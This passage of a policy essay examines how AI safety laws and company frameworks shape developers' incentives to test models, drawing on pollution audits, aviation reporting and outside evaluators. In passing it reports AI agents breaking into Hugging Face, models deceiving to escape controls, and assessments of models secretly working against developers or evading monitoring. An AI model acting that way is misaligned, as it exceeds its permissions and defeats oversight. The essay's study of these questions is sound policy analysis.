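These reasons are sensible, and neither concerns legal risk. But the separation does reduce Anthropic's legal risk, because the company can weaken or break a promise that appears only in its voluntary policy without violating its compliance framework. Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later", but this protection is much weaker for commitments outside the compliance framework. Those commitments still have some protection, because the law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them.

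The separation might even be good for safety. If California could enforce everything in the voluntary policy, Anthropic might promise less in it.

### The missing risk tiers at OpenAI

OpenAI also has two documents, and in September 2026 the Midas Project accused it of ignoring the legal one, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The framework, published that May, covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, where humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It describes three tiers of risk for most of these categories. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, then GPT-5.6 itself and Astra, without publishing a tier for any category. It alleged at least three violations of SB 53 in 2026, according to Forlini's *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*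 (2026).

OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" it had complied. It said its Preparedness Framework, under which it had published evaluations of these models, was still the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fit the legal requirements.

The missing tier makes little practical difference for cyberattacks. The legal document's top tier and the Preparedness Framework's Critical level have nearly the same definition, so readers could already infer most of the missing information from Astra's Critical rating.

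The allegation is stronger on loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess. The legal document states that OpenAI currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks and publishes details of its assessments when a model launches.

In its defense, OpenAI could point out that it promised to use the tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that it describes the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory except where they concern AI that improves itself. It may also have assessed the risk without publishing the result. Outsiders can't tell whether it skipped the test or withheld the result.

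Whether or not the allegation is correct, OpenAI was open to it because its framework was specific. If the framework had said only that OpenAI would consider loss of control, the Midas Project would have had much less to check. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, similarly told Fortune that the law lets companies choose their own rules but then requires them to follow those rules.

### New York and Illinois

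Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed on March 27, 2026 brought it closer to California's SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers must publish and follow their own frameworks from January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. They will therefore have the same reason to promise little.

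New York's law also gives the Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, which it might use to require more detailed frameworks. That would reduce the advantage of writing a vague one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation, although Governor Hochul's December 2025 announcement mentioned $3 million for repeat violations.

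Illinois's law, which the governor signed on July 7, 2026, draws heavily on the other two, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. It adds a mandatory annual audit, starting in 2028, in which an outside auditor hired by each large developer checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework requirements. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the auditor can see unredacted versions of what the company published. The audit should make it harder for a developer to skip a promised test unnoticed, but it does much less about tests the developer never promised.

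California may now move away from rules that companies write for themselves. In November 2026, a state report recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout development (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Newsom had signed two laws on outside verifiers in September. But the November proposals are only recommendations to a legislature that returns on December 7 (Wiblin, *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*).

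### The European Union requires the test

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests designed to provoke dangerous behaviour. A developer that skips the evaluation violates the Act even if it never promised to run one.

Under the EU AI Act, a developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission once its model's training exceeds 10^25 operations, or once the developer knows it will. The developer can argue that the model still poses no "systemic risk", the Act's term for certain large-scale harms, but it has to supply the evidence, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also apply the rules to a smaller model because of its abilities or number of users.

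These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission gained the power to fine developers only a year later. Models that were already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply. For a company with €10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is €300 million, which is more than many delays would cost. The Commission can also test a model itself and order a company to withdraw it from the market.

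The EU AI Act requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, so a company in the EU has more to gain from a weak test than from no test. A code of practice fills in the details. Signing it is voluntary (Meta refused in 2025), but it gives companies a recognized way to show that they comply. Signatories still write their own frameworks and define their own risk tiers, so the rigor of their tests depends largely on how closely the Commission examines those frameworks.

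A company also has some discretion over when to reassess a model it has already released. In its legal framework, which also serves as its public summary under the code, OpenAI promises to reassess the risk and send the regulator an updated report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. This duty depends on what the company knows, and a company that seldom tests a model after release will seldom have such grounds. OpenAI also promises to consider an update every six months for its most capable models, but it can skip the update if the model's abilities haven't materially changed or if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.

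### Computing power as a trigger

Compute thresholds are harder to dispute than the triggers in companies' own frameworks, which can depend on questions such as whether GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous. A developer can also work out before training begins whether a model will exceed a compute threshold.

Compute is a poor measure of danger. Better training methods let developers build equally capable models with less compute. A larger token budget can also let the same model do much more when it runs, and that extra computing doesn't count as training. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future.

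The revenue limit has a similar weakness. A well-funded company with no products could train a very large model and still avoid the duty to publish and follow a framework.

A threshold may also change how companies build models. SB 53 counts the computing used to train and modify a model, but it doesn't mention the computing used to generate training data. A developer could generate data with a large model, train a smaller model on it, and argue that the smaller one stays under the limit. This would be harder in the EU, where the Commission's guidelines do count computing used for this purpose. A developer could also stop training early and let the model do more computing each time someone uses it.

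Chip makers have already designed products to stay under a limit of this kind. In 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips that could exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of an existing chip with its data transfer rate reduced to 400 gigabytes per second. An AI developer at the frontier would give up a lot of capability by keeping training under 10^26 operations, so staying under the threshold seems more attractive for companies slightly behind the frontier.

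From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update these definitions. It must consider whether outsiders can verify that a company is covered, which should count against any trigger that relies on the company's own judgment. OpenAI wants "capability-based" national rules. Such rules would target dangerous models more accurately, but they would again give companies a reason to run weak tests.

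### Models that stay inside the company

A company can avoid some duties by using a model only internally. SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer makes a model available to outsiders for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. The EU's duties mostly apply to models that a company places on the market, although a company preparing a model for release must start assessing it earlier.

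SB 53 partly covers internal use. A large developer's framework must explain how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of this risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

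A company that has made no assessment has no summary to send. It may still be violating its framework if it promised an assessment there, but the public is unlikely to notice because these summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

SB 53's incident reporting rules don't close this gap, because a loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face fell outside these rules. OpenAI disclosed it anyway, then asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. Its proposed definition of a serious incident covers only conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information.

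An exemption in the incident rule helps preserve the incentive to test. A developer must report when its model deceives it to escape controls in a way that greatly increases the risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. A company can therefore test for deception without having to report each instance as an incident. The exemption could also tempt a company to describe an unplanned failure as part of a test. Test plans written beforehand would help a regulator tell the difference.

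The November recommendations would shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. The state would then learn something about a company's internal use even if the company had never assessed the risks of that use.

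### Employers who decide that the law does not apply

New York City's Local Law 144 leaves employers to decide whether it covers them. Since July 2023, employers who use certain automated tools to hire or promote people in the city have needed an independent audit for race and sex bias no more than a year old. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that they use the tool.

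The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 10% of men and 7% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 does not require an employer to stop using a tool with a low ratio, but the published figure could help a rejected applicant sue under other laws.

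An employer can avoid the audit by deciding that its tool is not covered. The law applies only if the tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. If recruiters see a score but officially give it no more weight than an interview, the employer can say no audit is required. To dispute this, an outsider would need to know how recruiters actually use the score.

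In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from only 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The researchers called this "null compliance" because a missing audit report did not show whether an employer had broken the law. Some of the 373 employers without a report may not have used such software, while others may have used it and decided that it fell outside the definition.

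Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have stopped using theirs. Employers who expected or received a bad result also had the most reason to decide that the law didn't cover them. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, so it is better evidence of how much discretion the law gives employers than of how many employers abused that discretion.

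The city did little to check whether companies were complying. The department that enforces the law relied mainly on complaints, but an applicant who never received a notice would seldom know there was a reason to complain. An audit published by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025 found that the department had received only two complaints in about two years, and that three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring software to the city's 311 helpline never reached it. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

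## Would weaker consequences produce more honest tests?

In the battery example, cutting the cost of the redesign from 100 to 30 made the full test the company's cheapest option. A regulator, or a company writing its own policy, could therefore try to get better tests by weakening the consequences of bad results. Anthropic did something like this in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy.

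### What Anthropic changed, and why

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. Stronger measures, such as protecting model weights from state-backed hackers, are now recommendations for the industry, and the implied commitment to pause is gone. In exchange, Anthropic (2026) promised a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which is a public list of nonbinding goals on which it grades itself, and a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover released models and any internal ones that Anthropic thinks add significant risk. Anthropic uses them to estimate the overall level of risk and explain why it is going ahead, which GovAI says no other frontier developer did in a structured way.

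Karnofsky, who had felt the pressure to find models harmless, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that risk reports will be easier to write honestly under the new policy. Under the old one, writers would have had to argue in each report either that the models were below the thresholds or that the safeguards met the requirements, because the alternative was a halt. Now they only have to describe the risk, whatever it is.

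The argument for weaker consequences is strongest when the evidence is unclear, as it often is. Anthropic's biological testing, for instance, has not settled whether the risk is low or high, partly because more powerful models are available by the time a long laboratory trial ends. If a policy requires a yes or no answer and "yes" triggers a halt, testers will tend to answer "no" in doubtful cases. They can report their uncertainty if no halt depends on the result.

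A severe consequence can also distort how a company applies the exceptions to a rule. The old policy had an escape clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was reaching the same thresholds without equivalent safeguards. GovAI points out that if Anthropic had kept the pause commitment and relied on this clause, it would have had a reason to argue that its own models added little risk, even when they added a lot.

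Reporting can influence a company even without a penalty. After Anthropic published a report on its safeguards in 2025, Karnofsky often heard colleagues object to proposed changes because they would have to explain them in the next update. He thinks the old policy likewise got most of its force from everyone knowing that the leadership had publicly set a goal, not from the threat of a pause.

### What a finding without consequences can change

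Critics doubt that a published finding will do much on its own. GovAI argues that a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have pushed others to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable while justifying the release would not get the same reaction. Chris Painter of METR worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with admitting the change before it had to break the old promise, but says that only statements of intent remain. He expects these to restrain the company only weakly once it decides it would rather not follow them.

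In the battery example, society's expected loss was 120 without a test and 21 with a full test and redesign. Suppose a softer rule requires companies only to publish their results, and all of them then test fully. If the publicity prevents a quarter of the harm (an invented share), the expected loss is 91. If companies either obey the strict rule honestly or don't test at all, the strict rule leads to a lower expected loss as long as more than about three in ten obey it.

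Karnofsky doesn't believe any frontier developer would pause for long because of a voluntary policy, and GovAI had also thought Anthropic was unlikely to. If they are right, a strict voluntary rule achieves little at the highest thresholds, and even a small effect from publicity would be an improvement. OpenAI's response to Astra suggests companies will accept delays of weeks, so the case for softening a rule is weaker when it requires a delay of that length.

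The calculation leaves out the effect on other companies. Eleven others had adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and GovAI fears that some will use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding reports of their own. Mowshowitz expects it to make others less willing to make sacrifices for safety. Karnofsky would like competitors to copy the new policy, and hopes that outsiders will compare the reports and shame companies with poor ones.

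If a company can drop a consequence when it is about to apply, outsiders also have less reason to believe the next one. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the company's old policy would bind it even if it later wanted to back out. He agrees that the policy was unworkable, but thinks people should still hold Anthropic to account for breaking a promise.

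The Risk Reports are also still largely self-assessment. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact. As of February, the policy required outside review only for significantly redacted reports on "highly capable" models, meaning those that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in certain sensitive fields. Karnofsky explains this high bar by saying that an unfair review would be hard to rebut without revealing secrets, and that few qualified organizations have no ties to Anthropic's staff. He would have preferred a somewhat lower bar, and Anthropic was already trying out outside reviews voluntarily.

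Removing the pause commitment gives Anthropic one less reason to understate risks in its reports, but the company still wants to sell its models, and an alarming report could bring lawsuits or new regulation. GovAI at first reacted rather negatively to the change. It became more positive on closer study, particularly because it thinks the Roadmap and Risk Reports make Anthropic more transparent and partly make up for the lost commitment. On balance, GovAI also prefers that Anthropic be honest about its constraints than make a promise it would not have kept.

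### Duties that apply whatever the result

A government can require tests without deciding in advance what consequences a bad result should have. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. For food, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that limited evidence of danger can be a reason to delay substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the evidence.

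Their 15 proposals include registering frontier models with the government, even those a company uses only internally. Developers would also have to assess the risks, pay for an independent assessment, and document their security measures, computing power and shutdown procedures. These duties are the same whether a model turns out to be safe or dangerous. In the cost model, *C* is close to zero and skipping the test is a violation. California's law on frontier developers has since adopted parts of this approach, though it leaves the choice of tests to the company.

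A company could still meet such a duty with a weak test. Casper and colleagues rely on the people who read the documents to prevent this. The public would get redacted versions and the authorities complete ones, and courts could compare a defendant's documents with those of its competitors. A developer whose assessment was much less thorough than everyone else's would face legal trouble after an accident.

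They also consider the objection that the documents could lead to stricter rules or lawsuits later. They reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded people, which is what evidence is for. That is a good answer to a company that wants to keep the public ignorant, but in giving it they concede that a bad result could still harm the company, though later and less certainly than an automatic halt would. A company will therefore have some reason to avoid any finding that others would act on.

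### Would anyone write a frank record?

If courts can read a company's safety documents, its staff may avoid writing anything alarming. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies about engineers who email a supervisor about a possible design fault, since the email may later help the other side in a lawsuit. They see this as a reason to make documentation compulsory, because companies that are free to choose will keep no record of dangers.

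Rules can force a company to produce a document, but they cannot ensure that it is frank. General Motors had plenty of documents about its ignition switch, but it had advised employees to avoid the word "defect". Comparing competitors' files would not help much if every company's lawyers had given the same advice. Bland wording can satisfy a duty to describe the risk more easily than a duty to keep raw results and test settings.

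Some American states weakened the consequences of environmental audits, in which companies check whether they are obeying pollution law. By August 2001, the EPA listed 26 states that kept these audits out of court, gave immunity for violations that companies reported and corrected, or did both. Keeping audits out of court makes it safer for companies to write frankly, but it keeps the findings from people who may have been harmed. The EPA considered these laws far too broad and threatened to take regulatory authority away from states that passed them. Its own policy offered lower fines to companies that disclosed what they found.

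### Lower fines for companies that report themselves

The Coors brewery in Colorado had shown why companies might want such an offer. In a costly review of its operations, Coors discovered that spilled beer was releasing illegal amounts of ethanol into the air, and it told the state. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines for emissions it would never have known about otherwise.

In *Environmental Self-Auditing*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) point out that a company that investigates itself creates memos, data and witnesses, which make it more likely to be caught for anything it doesn't fix. Suppose regulators catch 30% of violations at companies that have investigated and 15% at companies that haven't. With a fine of 3.3 times the harm, a company that investigated would expect to pay for exactly the harm it does, but a company that didn't would expect to pay for only half. Pfaff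 and Sanchirico's basic solution is to charge companies that didn't investigate a higher fine, which in this example would be 6.7 times the harm.

Regulators usually can't see whether a company investigated its own harm, but how they caught the company gives them some evidence. In Pfaff and Sanchirico's example, a revealing internal document plays a part in 70% of the cases against companies that investigated and 20% of the cases against those that didn't. With these figures, every company's expected fine would equal the harm it caused if regulators charged 1.3 times the harm when they found such a document and 8 times when they didn't. This reverses the usual legal treatment, in which a memo about a danger proves that the company knew and increases its punishment. Companies would also have much less reason to keep frank statements out of their files.

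EPA's 1995 Audit Policy was more cautious. Under the 2000 revision, EPA waived the punitive part of a fine if the company found the violation through systematic auditing, reported it within 21 days without prompting, corrected it within 60 days, took steps to prevent a repeat and cooperated. If the company met the other conditions but had found the violation some other way, EPA cut the punitive part by 75%. EPA could still collect whatever the company had gained by breaking the rule. The policy excluded repeated violations and any that had caused or might cause serious harm, and it gave only a loose assurance against criminal prosecution.

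By October 1999, about 670 organizations had disclosed actual or possible violations at more than 2,700 facilities. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) found that 91.5% of roughly 3,400 self-reported violations in cases from 1994 to 1999 concerned reporting or record-keeping, compared with 17.0% in EPA's ordinary enforcement cases. A 1998 EPA newsletter highlighted 600 disclosed violations, of which 511 were one telephone company's failures to tell the authorities about batteries containing acid. A missing report can be serious if firefighters need it, but the fines EPA proposed before any discount were also lower in the self-reported cases.

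Toffel and Short (2011) reported more positive results in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*. Companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also shifted enforcement effort away from these companies, and the improvement suggests that this was reasonable. A 2008 version of the paper reported strong evidence of both the improvement and the shift in enforcement at facilities with clean records, but no evidence of either at facilities with problematic records.

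These findings are compatible, because a company that reports a missing form may well run its plants carefully. But the companies chose to take part, and careful ones might have improved anyway. The later study is therefore better evidence that disclosure identifies trustworthy companies than that lower fines made companies look harder for problems.

### When leniency leads to more discoveries

The large share of paperwork violations makes sense if we separate the fine from the cost of correcting the problem. In the invented example below, a company may have an undiscovered violation that carries a fine of 10. If the company audits itself, it will find the violation and must report and correct it. If it doesn't, regulators may find the violation, and the company must then pay the fine and correct the problem. The table shows the company's costs if there is a violation, ignoring the cost of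 the audit.

| Rule | Cost of correction | Chance of being caught | Cost if it looks | Expected cost if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leniency | 1 | 20% | 11 | 2.2 |
| No fine for reported violations | 1 | 20% | 1 | 2.2 |
| No fine for reported violations | 5 | 20% | 5 | 3 |
| No fine for reported violations | 5 | 60% | 5 | 9 |
| Fine halved for everyone | 1 | 20% | 6 | 1.2 |

Waiving the fine is enough to persuade the company to look if the problem is cheap to correct, such as a missing form. If correction costs 5, the company will look only if regulators also raise the chance of catching it above one in three. Leniency thus works best alongside frequent inspections. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2007), an early draft of the study, reviews research showing that companies are most likely to report themselves when they fear being caught, for instance after a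 recent inspection. EPA sometimes made this link explicit, as when it invited small steel mills to report violations before it began inspecting more of them.

Halving the fine for everyone, by contrast, makes violations cheaper whether or not a company looks for them, so companies still have no financial reason to look. Leniency also achieves nothing if the company already knew about the problem and would have corrected it anyway. It can do harm if companies take less care because they expect a pardon. EPA guards against this by excluding repeated violations and by keeping the right to recover what the company gained. But EPA also denies leniency for violations that cause serious harm, where early discovery would be most valuable.

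Like EPA's policy, Anthropic's new policy makes an unwelcome finding less burdensome for the company. But EPA required a correction within 60 days, while Anthropic can report a serious risk and continue as before if it explains why. Anthropic also faced no inspector who might find the problem if it did not look.

### Confidential reports from pilots

American aviation has a longer record of trading leniency for information. Since the mid-1970s, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names before it shares the reports. NASA can't punish anyone, which makes it easier to trust than the FAA. The FAA can still record a violation it learns about from another source, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if they sent NASA a report within ten days.

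A pilot who files a report gets this protection only if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime, no accident and no lack of competence. It also doesn't apply if the FAA found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

Aviation's scheme helps people report what they already know more than it encourages them to find out what they don't. A pilot who has just flown at the wrong altitude usually knows it, and needs only a safe way to report it. An AI company could learn from similar reports by engineers who saw a model get around a control, but such reports would not make the company run a test it preferred to avoid. There is also little hard evidence of how much aviation's scheme achieves. Toffel and Short report that in 2004 GAO noted that the FAA and NASA had no formal national programme to evaluate its effectiveness.

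### Liability relief in exchange for tests

A similar bargain could cover products whose dangers nobody has studied. *When Less Liability May Mean More Precaution* (Dana, 2010) proposes one for nanotechnology, which uses engineered particles so small that some may pass from the skin or lungs into other organs. The makers of a wrinkle cream with such particles have little to fear from lawsuits, because few customers keep records of their cosmetics, and an illness could be as hard to trace to the cream as a cancer is to the untested solvent.

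Dana gives an example in which a harmful product is already on sale and a nearly free test would almost certainly reveal the harm. If the company tests and withdraws the product, it owes $3 million for the harm done so far. If it doesn't test, it could eventually owe $400 million, but the chance that anyone else traces the harm to the product is only 0.7%, so its expected bill is $2.8 million, or $200,000 less than if it tests. Halving its liability for the early harm would cut the cost of testing to $1.5 million, and the company would test and withdraw the product before most of the harm occurred.

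The relief needs conditions. If it covered every company that tested a product already on sale, some would drop the tests they now run before launch, which can prevent anyone from being exposed. Dana would therefore give relief only to companies that test both before and after launch. Because this asks more of companies, some will still choose not to test at all. The relief would cover claims that a company tested or monitored too little, but the company would remain fully liable for how it acted on dangers it knew of, including for keeping quiet about them.

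Companies could also accept the relief from lawsuits and still run poor tests. To guard against this, Dana proposes government oversight and public access to the results, with limits on what companies can withhold as trade secrets. Because restricting lawsuits might deprive injured customers of compensation, he suggests that the government could instead subsidize liability insurance and require all makers of such products to carry it.

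Recruiting the first company may be the hardest part. If two companies sell nearly identical sunscreens, each would rather let the other pay for the research. But once one tests and publishes, its findings make it more likely that someone will trace harm to the other's product, which gives the second company more reason to join. Dana therefore suggests offering the most relief to companies that join early.

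## Does it help if someone else runs the test?

An outside tester is more likely to report bad results if the company being tested cannot choose, pay or dismiss it. The best evidence comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

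### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat's most polluting plants have had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the smoke and wastewater, and report to the plant and the regulator. The written rules were strict. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for submitting a false report.

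But plants could shop around for a lenient auditor. They paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so auditors probably skipped many measurements. To check the auditors' reports, the researchers had independent engineering colleges measure the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particles from boiler chimneys, with most of these readings just below it. The colleges found that 59% of plants were above the limit.

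The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose about half of them to come under new rules. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. The colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched the repeats. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

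Under the old rules, auditors reported about 15% of all readings as above the limit, when the true share was about 44%. Under the new rules, they reported about 33%, when the true share was about 38%. The reform removed about four-fifths of the false reports. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so a switch to more honest firms does not explain the improvement.

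About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, and the dirtiest plants had made the largest cuts. These plants risked the most from an honest audit, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants. The reform left these penalties unchanged, so more honest testing doesn't always require weaker consequences.

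### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements, because every plant under the new rules got all three at once. Pay for accuracy started a year later, and Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that it improved reporting further.

They also argue that the parts depend on one another. A plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checked the readings. If plants still chose their auditors, repeat measurements would be a weak deterrent, because auditors known for leniency would keep winning contracts. A randomly assigned auditor will not do the work if the fee doesn't cover it.

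Repeating 20% of measurements can be enough if auditors make many visits. If a college has an independent 20% chance of repeating the measurements from each visit, an auditor who fakes ten visits has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of having at least one of them repeated. An auditor who fakes one visit has only a 20% chance.

The reform did less to prevent other kinds of test avoidance. Plants still knew the audit dates in advance, so they could run their pollution controls on those days and switch them off afterwards. In each of the two years, about 30% of plants under the new rules submitted no audit, roughly the same share as under the old rules. Some had closed or changed their products, but others said the audit requirement did not apply to them or chose to risk the penalty.

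### The dam that an outside firm declared stable

On January 25, 2019, a dam holding back mining waste collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. Four months earlier, the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, had declared the dam stable. The mining company Vale, which owned the dam, had hired TÜV SÜD. Without a valid declaration, Vale risked an order to stop operating there.

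Engineers judge a dam by its factor of safety, its strength divided by the load on it. A dam with a factor of 1 is about to fail. Experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3 for liquefaction, in which wet mining waste suddenly starts to flow like a liquid. Another consultancy, Potamos, calculated a factor of only 1.06 in 2017, according to Brazilian prosecutors. TÜV SÜD itself calculated 1.09, but judged this sufficient and signed.

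In May 2018 a TÜV SÜD engineer wrote to colleagues that, strictly speaking, they could not sign the declaration. He expected Vale to press them, as usual, and ask whether they would sign anyway. He later told police that he had understood a Vale manager's question as pressure to sign or lose the contract.

TÜV SÜD says the declaration met the Brazilian standards of the time and denies legal responsibility for the collapse. Vale has said it relied on expert reports and knew of no imminent danger. Engineers hired by Vale's lawyers found that the dam had shown no obvious signs of distress before it failed. This makes the calculations more important, because they were among the few warnings anyone had.

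Vale agreed in 2021 to pay the state of Minas Gerais about $7 billion in reparations. In 2023 it paid $55.9 million to settle a lawsuit in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused it of misleading investors about the safety of its dams. Prosecutors charged 16 people from the two companies with homicide in 2020, but disputes over which court should hear the case delayed it for years. A federal court scheduled hearings from February 2026 to May 2027.

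TÜV SÜD was a separate company from Vale and had a reputation to maintain, but its engineers still had little protection from pressure by a client that could take its business elsewhere. Gujarat's auditors were in the same position before the reform.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Until recently, independent evaluators mostly tested AI models remotely, through an interface like the one customers use. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue for having evaluators work inside the company, with access to its systems, staff and documents. METR carried out the first such assessment at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

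After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the chief executives of both companies promised to give evaluators access similar to an employee's. The table compares what the two companies then offered with the arrangements in the Gujarat experiment and those of other outside testers.

| | Who chooses the tester | Who pays | What the tester may see | Who sets the scope | Who can hold back findings |
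|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Chosen by lot | A central pool | Chimneys and wastewater outlets | The regulator | The regulator gets the report |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | No common fund; METR raises its own money | Most internal systems | Mostly METR | Anthropic, for narrow categories of information |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | No common fund | Selected models, data and staff | Agreed with OpenAI | OpenAI, for confidential information |
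| US and UK government institutes | The government, if the company consents | Taxpayers | What the company agrees to share | Agreed with the company | Depends on the agreement |
| California's verification organizations | The company | Usually the company | What the company agrees to share | The company and the auditor | The company, unless another law requires publication |

### Choosing and paying the evaluator

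Anthropic and OpenAI can choose evaluators they expect to be sympathetic, and the evaluators know this. In Axios's *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, former METR researcher Lawrence Chan says that companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side." He attributes short testing periods and limited access to this dependence.

Money is less of a problem for METR, which in August 2026 announced about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months. Losing access to Anthropic would probably not bankrupt METR, but it would lose the material for much of its work, and a rival evaluator might get that access instead.

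Anthropic also pays one of its evaluators, Faculty, which belongs to the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture is too large to depend on a single client, but it also makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. Anthropic acknowledges the problem, and *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the company said pooled or government funding would be better.

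### Access that stops short of an employee's

Six METR employees now have offices and computers at Anthropic, with about the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic fears leaks of the design because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company generally tries to share design details when they matter enough, after internal approval.

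The arrangements OpenAI announced on November 16 are narrower. OpenAI gave METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire separate tasks. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. Goodfire analyses the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI admits METR's assessment covers less than METR had proposed.

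OpenAI also influences whom assessors can talk to. If an employee not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied in the same report (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026) that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. It also said that the field has no standards yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

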